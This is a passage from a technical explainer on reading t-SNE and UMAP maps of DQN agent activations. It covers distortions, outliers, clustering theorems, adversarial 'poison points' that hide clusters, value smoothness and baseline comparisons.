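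Neighbourhoods can be hard to preserve even when the data are clustered. Snoeck and colleagues also studied random graphs with built-in clusters, where two rows are more likely to be neighbours if they are in the same cluster. The number of dimensions needed still grew like log n unless all the rows in a cluster were neighbours of each other, and for α above 1 it did so even then. They leave open what happens when the data lie on a smooth low-dimensional surface, and what share of neighbourhoods a plane can preserve, so an analyst has to measure that share for each table.

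### What t-SNE keeps on real data

De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets: 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, 23,800 mouse brain cells, 20,300 cells from lab-grown primate brain tissue and 3,450 human genomes. They measured local quality by the share of each point's 10 nearest neighbours that stayed among its 10 nearest in the map, and global quality by the correlation between pairwise distances in the map and in the original data. Across the four data sets, t-SNE had the best local quality, while PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS) had the best global quality. MDS places points so that map distances match the original distances as closely as possible.

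None of the data sets came from an agent, but the Wikipedia paragraphs are fairly similar to agent activations, because a language model had turned each one into a vector of 768 numbers. t-SNE drew many small groups of paragraphs that matched recognisable topics, down to individual countries. PCA and especially MDS drew a fuzzy cloud. The first two principal components held only 6.6% of the variance, and the distances between paragraphs were nearly all alike, so a map that preserved distances could show little. A map whose distances correlate better with the original ones is therefore not necessarily more useful.

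In the mouse cell data, PCA and MDS showed three major classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neuronal cells. t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen families of cells but not which class each family belonged to. In the genetic data, t-SNE could place a person with parents from two continents inside one group instead of between the two. Similarly, game states in which an agent is passing from one situation to another may join one of the two groups on a t-SNE map, making the change look more abrupt than it is in activation space.

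Analysts can report both measures next to an activation map, as de Bodt and colleagues advise whenever an argument relies heavily on a map. The scores are easier to use for comparing maps than for judging a single one, because the best recall possible in a two-dimensional map of the same data is usually unknown. A recall of 0.3 might be close to that limit or well below it. An average score also hides differences between regions of the map. Colouring each point by its own recall shows where neighbours are preserved.

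### Gaps, positions and sizes

Because t-SNE sets a separate bandwidth for every row, the gaps between groups and the tightness of each group are weak evidence of how the agent represents situations. A wide gap may not mean that the agent represents two groups of situations very differently, and a tight group may not mean that it treats the situations in it as nearly identical.

The four vectors A to D from the earlier example lie at 0, 1, 4 and 5. Suppose a second group of four lies a thousand units away, with all its internal distances ten times as large. At perplexity 2, A has a bandwidth of about 2.24, and its counterpart in the second group has one of about 22.4. Dividing each distance by its bandwidth gives the same numbers in both groups, so their affinities are identical, and the tenfold difference in spread does not affect the size at which t-SNE draws them. A group's size on the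 map depends more on how many rows it has, so a large island may only mean that the agent spent a lot of time in that situation.

The gap between the two groups on the map is no more informative. The affinities between the groups are already practically zero, so moving the second group ten times further away in the original space would not change the t-SNE loss of any map.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found the same loss of scale in measurements of cells from mouse embryos. They identified more than 2.5 million sets of three to eight cells in which every cell was equally far from every other. These distances were small in some sets and large in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds of set in the same way, so a viewer could not tell them apart.

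Researchers compared embryos grown inside and outside the uterus by how densely each kind of cell filled different parts of the map. With some neighbour settings, a population of cells seemed to exist in only one condition, but with different settings it overlapped with cells from the other condition. Comparing the densities of winning and losing episodes on an activation map could mislead in the same way. Counting rows within a fixed distance in activation space is safer.

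The relative positions of the groups depend heavily on where the points start. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, warn that naive use of t-SNE often misrepresents this global layout. They recommend starting from PCA, using a high learning rate (larger steps) and combining affinities from several scales. The layout is then better grounded, but distances on the map still can't be read as measurements. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks from the axes, because tick marks suggest that a viewer can measure distances between points or groups.

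### Outliers and rare game states

Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE limits how far any single point can stand out from the rest of the map, whatever the data. Unusual game states may therefore not stand apart clearly enough to help a researcher find an agent's failures. The paper measures how far a point stands out with an outlier number, which is the width of the widest empty strip separating the point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1, if their diameter is smaller). If that diameter is at least 1, an outlier number of 2 means that the strip is twice as wide as the diameter.

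The theorem covers every map that gradient descent can converge to. For large tables, the outlier number on such a map is at most about 3.27, while that of the activation vector itself can be a thousand or a million.

The limit exists because t-SNE computes affinities differently in activation space and on the map. In activation space it averages them, which gives even the most isolated row a total of at least 1/(2n). On the map, affinities depend on the actual distances between points and have no such minimum. Suppose the distance from the outlier to its nearest point is ten times the diameter of the rest of the points, on a map many units across. The outlier's map affinities then add up to at most about 1/(100n), a fiftieth of the minimum in activation space. Attraction therefore exceeds repulsion, and the outlier moves inwards. It can stop only where the two forces balance, which the proof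 shows must be within the limit.

In practice the effect is much stronger than the bound suggests. On the data Bergam and colleagues tried, t-SNE seldom drew a point with an outlier number above 0.2. On a map whose other points span 10 centimetres, an outlier number of 0.2 is a gap of 2 centimetres. t-SNE placed some outliers in the middle of the other points. PCA roughly preserved the outlier numbers.

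One of their tests used records of 284,807 financial transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. They drew a sample of 5,050 points with 30 columns, including 50 frauds. In the original 30 dimensions, a flat boundary could separate each fraud from all the regular points. PCA mostly kept the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the regular points. In another test, they added 1,100 distant outliers to vectors representing 2,225 BBC news articles. t-SNE placed the outliers around the five topic groups without disturbing them, so a third of the points on the map were outliers but could not be recognised as such. UMAP also hid outliers, but tended to place them deep inside groups, whereas t-SNE put them at the edges.

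A brief failure can easily produce too few rows to form its own group. A DQN makes 15 decisions a second, so a single one-second failure leaves 15 rows in the table. Even if these rows are very close together and far from everything else, each has only 14 neighbours within the group. At perplexity 30, t-SNE widens their bandwidths until rows outside the group also receive some affinity, which pulls the failure towards ordinary play. A situation that fills many more rows than the perplexity can form an island, as Breakout states caused by an emulator bug did on a map by Zahavy and colleagues.

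A map without isolated points is not evidence that the agent met no unusual states. One can look for such states in the table by calculating each row's distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour in activation space, sorting the rows by that distance and looking at the screens for the highest values. But a failure may not be an outlier. If the network represents a losing position much like a safe one, which may be why the agent fails, the row will have many close neighbours. Finding these cases requires the reward column, or a comparison of the estimated value with the return the agent later received.

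### The elephant dispute

Such maps have been disputed most sharply in single-cell genomics, where each row of the table is a cell and each column records the activity of a gene. Chari and Pachter argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so badly that the maps are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses". They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest on the map, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no cells. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings on the maps and those in the data was at most 0.4.

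To show how little the shape of a map might mean, Chari and Pachter built Picasso, a neural network that arranges data in any chosen outline, such as an elephant. They scored its maps on how well they preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. By these measures the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, and it did better on spread. They object to exploring data with such maps because a viewer has to know already which features are distortions. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell whether a feature comes from the method or the data. They would prefer separate analyses that each address one question and use more dimensions.

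Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. Both scores used for the elephant measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. Biologists usually want to see which cells belong together, so Lause and colleagues added measures of neighbourhoods and classes. On all three data sets, t-SNE and UMAP kept more than 15% of the ten nearest neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept less than 5%. Predictions of a cell's type from its neighbours on the map were correct for more than 90% of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, but for less than 62% with PCA and the elephant.

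The cell types came from clustering the same kind of data, which could have favoured maps that show clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells whose true types they knew, and reached the same conclusions. They agree that maps distort distances, advise against using map coordinates in further calculations, and want any finding checked in the original data. But they endorse using the maps for exploration, which Chari and Pachter reject.

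The two sides' measurements of individual neighbours hardly conflict. A Jaccard distance of 0.7 between two lists of 30 means that they share about 14 entries, or 46%. Lause and colleagues found a recall below 40% for every method. By either measure, most of a point's neighbours on the map are not among its nearest neighbours in the data. The two sides disagree over whether it is good enough for these other neighbours to be of the same type as the point. On that question, the evidence favours Lause and colleagues for the data they tested, and the elephant comparison does not count against them because it did not measure neighbours. However, Chari and Pachter found that predicting a cell's label worked less well on the map than in more dimensions. They used partly different data sets and 50 neighbours instead of 10, so the result may depend on the data and the labels.

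For an agent, a point's surroundings on the map may therefore indicate what kind of situation it belongs to, but they do not reliably identify the game states the network represents most similarly. Game states have no agreed types, so an analyst has to choose a label from the table, such as whether the ball is in the top, middle or bottom third of the screen. The analyst can then compute what share of a point's ten nearest neighbours have the same label as the point, both on the map and in activation space. A lower share on the map means that it has mixed situations the network keeps apart, while a higher share means that it makes them look more distinct than they are in the network. In the cell data, Lause and colleagues found that types formed much more compact and separate groups on t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original measurements. They suggest that distances in so many dimensions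 are a poor guide, and that a map may be better if it does not preserve them.

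## When clusters on the map are clusters in the network

To find out whether a gap on the map also exists in activation space, the analyst needs to measure clustering on the 512 columns themselves.

### Measuring a cluster without the map

A common choice is the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1987. It takes a table whose rows someone has already divided into groups. For row i, a(i) is the average distance to the other rows in its own group. The average distance to the rows of each other group gives further numbers, and b(i) is the smallest of them. The score of the row is

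s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of the grouping is the average over all rows. A row near 1 is much closer to its own group than to any other. A row near 0 is about equally far from two groups, and a negative score means that another group is closer. A row alone in its group gets 0.

The four vectors A to D lie at 0, 1, 4 and 5, with A and B in one group and C and D in the other. For A, a is 1 and b is (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5, so its score is 3.5/4.5, or 0.78. B scores 0.71, and by symmetry the average over all four is 0.75. Pairing A with C and B with D instead gives an average of −0.38.

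A cluster in activation space is a group of rows that this kind of measurement, made on the 512 columns, separates from the other rows. A visual group is a set of points that look separate on the map. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) defined visual groups precisely in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*. In their simplest case, a cluster is visible if, for each of its points, every other member is at most half as far away on the map as any point outside the cluster. They call this a first attempt because people also see two parallel lines as two groups, but the lines fail the test.

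### When real clusters produce visual groups

Theorists have shown that t-SNE separates clusters that are distinct enough to begin with. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, studied the early exaggeration phase. Their proof needs three conditions:

- Any two rows of a cluster have at least a tenth of the affinity they would have if every row shared its affinity equally among its own cluster.
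- The exaggeration factor and the step size suit the number of rows. If their product is too large the points fail to settle, and if it is too small they barely move.
- All points start close together, within 0.01 of the centre in each direction.

Under these conditions, each cluster's diameter on the map shrinks exponentially to a limit that depends mainly on its rows' affinity with other clusters. With the usual factor of 12 and step size of 200, the second condition holds for tables of up to roughly 24,000 rows. In larger tables the clusters still contract, but more slowly.

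The proof does not rule out two clusters contracting to the same place, although Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely when the starting positions are random. They conclude that the data have at least as many clusters as the map has separate groups. This conclusion applies only to data already known to be clustered, so an analyst cannot use it to show that a table of activations has clusters.

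Arora and colleagues closed the gap in the proof by tracking the centre of each cluster. When the starting positions are random, the centres begin a small distance apart. If the affinities between clusters are weak enough, the centres hardly move while the points around them contract, so the clusters end up separate. With probability at least 0.99, every cluster becomes visible in the sense defined above.

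This stronger result has stricter conditions. Each cluster must have at least a tenth of the average number of rows. Distances within a cluster must also be nearly equal. For some typical squared distance b, every two rows of the cluster must have a squared distance of at least b/(1 + γ), and each row must have just over half of its cluster within a squared distance of b. Rows from different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ·log n) times the larger of the two b values. The number γ measures how uneven the distances within clusters are, and more uneven clusters must be further apart.

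For 120,000 rows, log n is about 11.7, so with γ at 0.1, different clusters need to be only about 1.5 times as far apart as typical rows of the same cluster. But recorded play contains many nearly identical rows. If the closest two rows of a cluster are a tenth of the typical distance apart, γ is at least 99 and the clusters must be about 34 times as far apart as typical rows within them. Few activation tables are likely to meet that condition unless the analyst first thins out the rows.

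High-dimensional clouds of independent points meet the conditions much more easily. For round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, the required distance between centres grows roughly like d^(1/4), while a point's typical distance from its own centre grows like d^(1/2). t-SNE can therefore separate clouds whose centres are much closer together than the clouds are wide. Arora and colleagues also studied two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. They proved that the inner cloud becomes visible, apart from a small share of errors, but made no such claim for the outer one.

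The exaggeration and perplexity settings in these proofs differ from those behind most published maps. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, point out that theorists let the exaggeration factor grow with the number of rows, whereas software uses 12. Arora and colleagues remark that a sensible perplexity is roughly the size of the expected clusters, which may be thousands of rows in a long recording. At perplexity 30, Barnes-Hut t-SNE keeps 90 neighbours per row, so in any cluster of more than 181 rows some pairs must have an affinity of exactly zero. Such a cluster fails the first of Linderman and Steinerberger's conditions, however distinct it is. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, t-SNE may still separate the cluster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

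The guarantees also cover only the early phase, and Li and Mossel found that the map could change considerably afterwards. They prove that if all rows are equally far apart, the map that minimises t-SNE's objective puts every point in the same place. For points spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, whose distances are nearly equal, the best map squeezes almost all of them into a tiny disc (the proof uses one bandwidth for all rows). The same holds after removing a thin band around the equator, which leaves two separate caps. Arora's result suggests that the early phase should pull these caps apart. Both results can hold, and Li and Mossel's own trials mostly suggested that they do. The points crowd together, but under magnification the caps form two groups, with many false neighbours inside each.

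### Adding a constant to every squared distance

All of these results assume clusters in the data and prove that groups appear on the map. A person looking at a map has to do the reverse and infer clusters from groups, which the theorems don't justify. A visual group could come from a strong cluster, a barely detectable one or none.

Bergam and colleagues built their counterexamples on a property of the affinities. Suppose that every squared distance in the table grows by the same constant C. The weight of row j in the neighbourhood of row i becomes

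exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) · exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The first factor on the right is the same for every j. It appears in the numerator of the affinity and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities therefore stay the same at any given bandwidth. Perplexity depends only on the affinities, so the search also finds the same bandwidth. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 to the squared distances from A.

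| From A to | Distance | Squared distance | After adding 1,000 | New distance | Affinity at σ = 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 31.6 | 0.589 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 1,016 | 31.9 | 0.256 |
| D | 5 | 25 | 1,025 | 32.0 | 0.155 |

D used to be five times as far from A as B was, and now it is about 1.2% further from A than B is. After the same change to all six pairs, the silhouette score of the grouping falls from 0.75 to 0.008. In both cases, t-SNE receives exactly the same affinities and has the same set of possible maps.

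We can construct points with these new distances by giving each row its own extra axis and moving the row √500, or about 22.4, along it. Any two rows then differ on two of the extra axes, which adds 500 + 500 to their squared distance. Multiplying all distances by a constant also leaves the affinities unchanged, as the earlier example of a group with ten times the spread showed. Together, the two operations can make all rows of any table almost equally far apart without changing its maps.

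Bergam and colleagues state the consequence as a theorem. For any table with a meaningful silhouette score, divided into groups of at least two rows, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second table with ε times the silhouette score and the same stationary maps at every perplexity. Stationary maps are the arrangements at which the gradient is zero. In one family of examples, the map shows two perfect groups with a silhouette score of 1, while the score of the data can take any value between 0 and 1.

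They demonstrated this on a standard set of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. From this data they computed an "impostor" dataset with the same t-SNE maps but much weaker clusters. In a chart of all pairwise distances, the blocks that mark the cell groups stood out far less for the impostor than for the original. UMAP also produced similar groups for both, although some of them were in different places.

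According to a companion theorem, any two maps that t-SNE can produce with n points, however different, can come from two tables whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. This is because one can inflate the table behind each map until all its distances are nearly equal, which makes the two tables nearly equal to each other. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1%, and got very different maps depending on the change. UMAP was just as unstable on these tables.

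The optimisation alone can also produce visual groups. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, consider data with rotational symmetry, such as a single round cloud, which has no clusters. They construct infinitely many essentially different arrangements with zero gradient, some of which show separate groups. For two-dimensional maps, the argument depends on two unproven conjectures. A zero gradient also doesn't guarantee that the algorithm would settle there, because the arrangement could be unstable. Still, the result is another reason to compare maps from several starting positions.

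### Clusters that the map fails to show

t-SNE can also make the opposite error and hide groups that are clear in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two separate groups. When they added one point at the mean of the 400, which they call a poison point, the two groups disappeared from the map. PCA still showed both clouds, with the extra point between them. The effect persisted in sets of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

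The poison point in the middle has so much influence because it is the nearest neighbour of practically every other point. Suppose each coordinate has a variance of 1 and the centres of the clouds are 20 apart. Two points from the same cloud differ at random in all 2,000 coordinates, and each coordinate adds 2 to their squared distance on average, for a total of about 4,000. For points from different clouds, the gap between the centres adds 20² = 400, for a total of about 4,400. The mean has almost no random part, so its squared distance from any point is only about 2,000, plus 10² = 100 for half the gap between the centres, or 2,100. The distances are therefore about 63 within a cloud, 66 between clouds and 46 to the mean.

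The poison point then takes affinity that would otherwise go to the rest of the cloud. If all distances had these typical values, at perplexity 30 the poison point would receive about 54% of each row's affinity, and each of the 199 other members of the row's cloud less than 0.2%. With so much weight on one neighbour, t-SNE has to use a wide bandwidth to reach a perplexity of 30. At that bandwidth, a point in the other cloud gets about 30% as much affinity as one in the same cloud. Without the poison point, the bandwidth would be much narrower and the other cloud would get almost no affinity.

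Bergam and colleagues prove that the loss can be total at a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. They describe one table in which all rows are equally far apart and another with two clusters and a silhouette score of 0.42. Adding one suitable point to each table gives both the same affinities, so a reader cannot tell them apart from a t-SNE map.

They also tried the attack on the 1,024-dimensional BBC news vectors from their outlier test. They added 220 poison points, each halfway between a central point of the data and the average of ten random articles. This halved the silhouette score of the original articles on the map, measured by topic. The 1,100 distant outliers had done no such damage, so points between clusters harm a t-SNE map more than points far from everything.

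Bergam and colleagues chose these points to damage the map, and recorded play has some protection against them. A poison point would have to be closer to a row than the moments just before and after it to become that row's nearest neighbour. Thinning out the recording removes this protection. A single poison point affected UMAP less, but several could still change the shape of its groups.

t-SNE can fail to show clusters even when nobody has tampered with the data. In 2021, Yang, Chen and Corander collected real data sets that other methods could divide into good clusters but t-SNE could not, even when they varied the perplexity and the optimisation algorithm. According to Bergam and colleagues, these data sets did not meet the separation conditions in Arora's theorem. The team also found that a map with a lower loss can show the clusters less well, according to Haridas and Murray, who saw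 the same thing in their own examples. An analyst who runs t-SNE several times and keeps the map with the lowest loss may therefore discard the one that shows the clusters best.

### How much the counterexamples prove

Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so each row of the impostor has the same neighbours, in the same order, as in the original. When Bergam and colleagues merged the cells step by step into larger groups, the resulting trees also had corresponding structures. The map therefore correctly shows which cells belong together, but not how strongly. Whether its groups are false depends on how one defines a cluster, because the impostor has the same clusters as the original by neighbour order but almost none by relative distance.

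The silhouette score understates how separate the two clouds in the arithmetic above are. Their centres are 20 standard deviations apart, and along a line through both centres the clouds are far from overlapping. Yet the score is only about 0.05, because random variation in 2,000 coordinates adds about 4,000 to every squared distance. t-SNE ignores that constant, so it filters out the noise and shows two groups. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this use. When they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000 in one experiment, the map of two Gaussian clouds stayed much the same, even though the distances in the data became increasingly similar.

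Exact impostors are also impossible in most activation tables. Adding a constant to all squared distances among n rows requires n − 1 dimensions, so the impostor of the 2,638 cells needs 2,637 of them instead of 50. A table with 512 columns can be an exact impostor only if it has at most 513 rows. Noise spread over 512 columns only roughly adds a constant. If it adds 1,000 to the squared distances on average, the amount varies by about 60 from pair to pair, which is enough to hide the differences between squared distances of 1, 16 and 25.

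Running PCA first, as Zahavy's team did to reduce 512 columns to 50, breaks the exact invariance because it discards much of what the constant added. When Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, tables with very different silhouette scores no longer had identical maps, but their maps were still similar.

The positive and negative results concern different claims. Clear visual groups are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the rows differ systematically, at least if the groups reappear when t-SNE is run from other starting positions, but they are poor evidence that the network keeps the situations far apart. A map without groups is also weak evidence that the activations have none.

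### Tests in activation space

de Bodt and colleagues advise against running a clustering algorithm on the two map coordinates, since it will pick up the distortions of the map. It is better to cluster the 512 columns, or a few dozen principal components, before drawing anything, and then to colour the map by the result. If a visual group coincides with one of these clusters, two procedures agree on it. How much that is worth depends on how different the procedures are. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using t-SNE and spectral clustering to confirm each other, because early exaggeration itself behaves much like spectral clustering. A method such as k-means, which assigns each row to the nearest of k centres and works directly with distances, offers a more independent check. It has its own weakness, which is that it returns k groups whether or not the data have any.

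The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are in activation space, but it needs a baseline for comparison. Points spread evenly along a line have no gap, yet cutting the line in the middle gives two groups with a score of about 0.63. Cutting a round Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions in half gives a score of about 0.001. The analyst can compute a baseline by generating artificial rows from one Gaussian cloud with the same means and covariances as the activations, then clustering and scoring them in the same way. A higher score for the real activations shows that they do not form a single Gaussian cloud, but it does not show that there is a gap between the groups.

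To look for a gap, the analyst can find the centres of two groups in half of the episodes, then plot the rows from the other half by their position along the line through those centres. Two heaps with an empty stretch between them indicate separate clusters. One continuous heap means that t-SNE or the clustering algorithm has divided a continuum, at least along that line. Using new episodes matters because, with 512 columns, a direction can by chance separate the rows used to find it. Leaving out pairs of rows from the same episode when computing a(i) and b(i) also helps, because near-copies reduce the average distance within each group and raise the silhouette score.

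Because t-SNE received 50 principal components rather than the full 512 columns, the scores in the two should also be compared. If the score is high in the components but close to the baseline in the full table, the groups are distinct only after PCA removes the other 462 directions. Those directions may be noise, or the network may use them.

To check for missing clusters, the analyst can count, for each row, how many other rows have it among their ten nearest neighbours in activation space. These counts always average ten. A row with a count in the hundreds or thousands acts like a poison point. The analyst can look at its game screen, then remove the row and redraw the map.

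## What it means for two states to lie close together

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens from behind orange bunkers. Mnih and colleagues had their DQN play the game for two hours, then ran t-SNE on the activation vectors of its last hidden layer. They coloured each point by the network's predicted value, from dark blue (lowest) to dark red (highest). Because they had set every positive reward to 1 during training, the value is roughly a prediction of how many aliens the agent will soon hit, regardless of how many points each is worth.

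"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" shows screenshots for selected points around its t-SNE map of Space Invaders states. The agent assigned high values to screens full of aliens and to nearly empty ones, because clearing a screen brings on a new full one. It assigned lower values to half-empty screens. The full and nearly empty screens were in different parts of the map, so states with similar values do not necessarily lie close together.

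Screens that looked alike tended to be neighbours, as the team had expected. The team was more interested in some screens that looked less alike but still had nearby points and similar values. They attributed this to the bunkers mattering little near the end of a level. They wrote only that they had found "instances" of such pairs, "consistent with the notion" that the network can learn representations that support adaptive behaviour. This caution is justified, because a few screenshots out of about 108,000 rows cannot show how common such pairs are. The map also does not test the bunker explanation, though it is plausible.

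On the team's map of combined human and agent play, the human's points and the agent's formed overlapping clusters. Mnih and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation generalises to play by others, and that the agent goes through sequences of states similar to the human's. The overlap supports the first conclusion in a limited sense, since the network seems to encode many of the human's screens much like the agent's. But some overlap is to be expected when two players produce similar screens of the same game. One could measure the overlap by counting how many of each human state's nearest neighbours in activation space come from the agent's play. If the two sets were fully mixed, about 80% would, because human play made up a fifth of the recorded time. The second conclusion depends on the order of the points, which the map's two colours do not show.

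### Four reasons for closeness

Two game states can have similar activation vectors for at least four reasons, and each suggests that the network has learned something different.

| Possible reason | Why a DQN might show it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pixels | A small change to the input usually causes a small change in every layer | Compare each row's ten nearest neighbours in activation space with its ten nearest among the 28,224 input numbers |
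| Adjacent moments in one episode | Consecutive inputs share three of their four pictures | Ignore all neighbours from the same episode and see how close the remaining ones are |
| Similar value | The network computes the value from these activations | Take pairs whose screens differ equally, and compare those with similar and different values |
| Same best action | The output layer has to rank the same action first | Take pairs with similar screens and values, and compare those with the same and different best actions |

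These reasons usually occur together. Two consecutive moments look alike, have nearly the same value and often call for the same action, so their closeness doesn't show which of the four reasons explains it. Pairs to which only some of the reasons apply are more informative. In Pong, a ball approaching the top of the screen and one approaching the bottom can have the same value but require opposite moves. In Space Invaders, two screens from late in a level, taken from different episodes, can have the same aliens in the same places but different bunkers.

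An analyst can collect many such pairs by matching, for example by taking pairs from different episodes and keeping those whose screens differ by about the same amount and whose values are nearly equal. The analyst then splits these pairs by whether the best action is the same. If the pairs with the same best action are clearly closer in activation space, the network's arrangement reflects the choice of action as well as appearance and value. The pairs are not independent observations, because each row belongs to many of them, so repeating the calculation on separate sets of episodes gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

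For value, the colours on the map look like a ready-made test, but they are a weak one.

### Why smooth colours are partly built in

As the formula for the output layer showed, two game states with activation vectors h and h′ differ in the Q-value of action a by Σⱼ uₐⱼ·(hⱼ − h′ⱼ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such a sum of products is never larger than the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together:

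|Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| ≤ ‖uₐ‖ · ‖h − h′‖

The value is the highest of the Q-values. If no Q-value changes by more than a certain amount, the highest cannot either, so

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L · ‖h − h′‖

where L is the length of the longest of the weight vectors uₐ. Suppose L is 0.5. Two activation vectors 0.2 apart can then differ in value by at most 0.1. The actual difference is often much smaller, because the bound is reached only when h − h′ points exactly along the weight vector. A step in a random direction in 512 dimensions typically has only about 1/√512 of its length, or 4%, along any given vector.

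This derivation does not depend on training. An untrained network with random output weights would also give neighbouring activation vectors similar values, so colouring its map by those values would produce smooth patches too. Mnih and colleagues report that the points for late-level screens in Space Invaders were close together and had similar values. If the activation vectors for those screens are also close, the similar values largely follow from that and are not separate evidence.

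Colour need not change gradually across a whole region of the map, because the smoothness is only partly built in. The bound allows visible jumps in colour if the output weights are large compared with the distances between neighbours. It also applies to distances in activation space, and many neighbours on a t-SNE map are not neighbours in that space.

A stricter test is to colour the points by something the network did not compute, such as the discounted return the agent later received. This return also varies smoothly within an episode, because consecutive states share nearly the same future, so the test has to compare neighbours from different episodes. If their returns are much more alike than those of random pairs, the activations carry information about future reward.

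### Large distances without effect, small ones that change the move

The bound works in only one direction. Two states can have similar Q-values even when their activation vectors are far apart, because at least 506 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on the six Q-values in Pong. The DQN games had between 4 and 18 actions, so in each game at least 494 dimensions have no effect. In Pong, at most five dimensions affect which action is chosen, because adding the same amount to all six Q-values does not change which is highest.

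Euclidean distance counts all 512 hidden units equally. Suppose a network has three hidden units and two actions. The Q-value of "up" equals the first unit's activation, the Q-value of "down" equals the second's, and the third unit does not affect either.

| Game state | Activation vector | Q of "up" | Q of "down" | Move | Distance from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.70, 0.69, 0) | 0.70 | 0.69 | up | 0 |
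| F | (0.70, 0.69, 5) | 0.70 | 0.69 | up | 5 |
| G | (0.69, 0.70, 0) | 0.69 | 0.70 | down | 0.014 |

The agent treats E and F identically but chooses different moves in E and G, even though E is more than 350 times as far from F as from G. All three states have a value of 0.70, so colouring by value would not show which ones the agent treats alike. In general, the shortest step that closes the gap between two Q-values has a length equal to the gap divided by ‖uₐ − u_b‖, the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. When the actions are nearly tied, that step can be tiny. By the agent's own estimates, the two actions are then almost equally good, so a mixture of best actions among close neighbours may only mean that the choice hardly matters there. The analyst should check the gap between the two highest Q-values before interpreting such a mixture.

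To measure how much of the distance between an agent's activation vectors affects the Q-values, one can project each difference h − h′ onto the space spanned by the six weight vectors and divide the squared length of the projection by the squared length of the whole difference. If the vectors differed in random directions, this share would average 6/512, or 1.2%. Training adjusts the activations through these same weights, so the share in a trained agent may well be higher. The rest of the difference still describes how the network encodes the screen, but in a DQN it does not affect the current move. One can also run t-SNE on the six Q-values instead of the 512 activations and compare the two maps. A group that appears only on the map of activations then reflects differences that the output layer ignores.

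### Baselines

A single map of a trained network cannot show whether training produced the arrangement, because there is nothing to compare it with. Four other maps, or the same neighbour counts without maps, would provide the comparison.

The simplest comparison runs t-SNE on the raw pixels, the 28,224 input numbers for each of the same states, to show which groups exist before the network processes them. Full Space Invaders screens would probably form a group there too, since they share so many pixels. The late-level screens with different bunkers are more informative, because the pixel map should separate them even though the activation map groups them together. Mnih and colleagues judged by eye that these screens looked less alike, and their article includes no pixel map.

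A map of an untrained network with the same architecture shows which groups form without learning from reward. Even with random weights, similar screens tend to get similar activation vectors, because similar inputs give similar weighted sums and the rectifiers never enlarge a difference.

Mapping earlier layers shows where in the network a group of states first appears. If the group is already present in the 12,800 outputs of the first convolutional layer, the later layers have only preserved it. *Policy Distillation* mapped layers at both ends of its network.

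The fourth baseline uses game states far apart in time. Keeping one row every ten seconds removes nearly all the near-copies but leaves only 720 rows from two hours of play. Keeping all the rows and counting only neighbours from other episodes wastes less data.

Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, combined several of these controls. They used 10,000 evenly spaced states from Pointmass, a task in which an agent moves around a plane. Because these states didn't come from recorded episodes, no group could come from adjacent moments of play. They displayed the states next to t-SNE maps of three encoders, the networks that turn a state into a list of numbers. One encoder was untrained, one was trained only to predict its own next output, and one was trained to do this with a penalty that kept its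 outputs diverse. According to Jajoo and colleagues, the encoder trained on prediction alone failed to capture the layout of the plane, while the one with the penalty captured it better.

Training can leave a representation less orderly than hoped, which a map of the best encoder alone would not have shown. The team judged the maps by eye and also measured the outputs directly. On training data from several tasks, the average similarity between the outputs for different states rose during training without the penalty. t-SNE ignores the overall scale of distances, so its maps cannot show that all points have drawn closer together. The maps must have lost their layout because of changes in which states are neighbours, or because of the optimisation.

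Policies built on the untrained encoder scored an average of 183 across four Pointmass goals, compared with 671 for the full method. Random features were clearly worse, but they still carried usable information, which makes an untrained network a serious baseline. The encoder received a few measurements instead of images and learned without reward, so the results do not transfer directly to a DQN, although the design of the test would.

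### An exact notion of behavioural similarity

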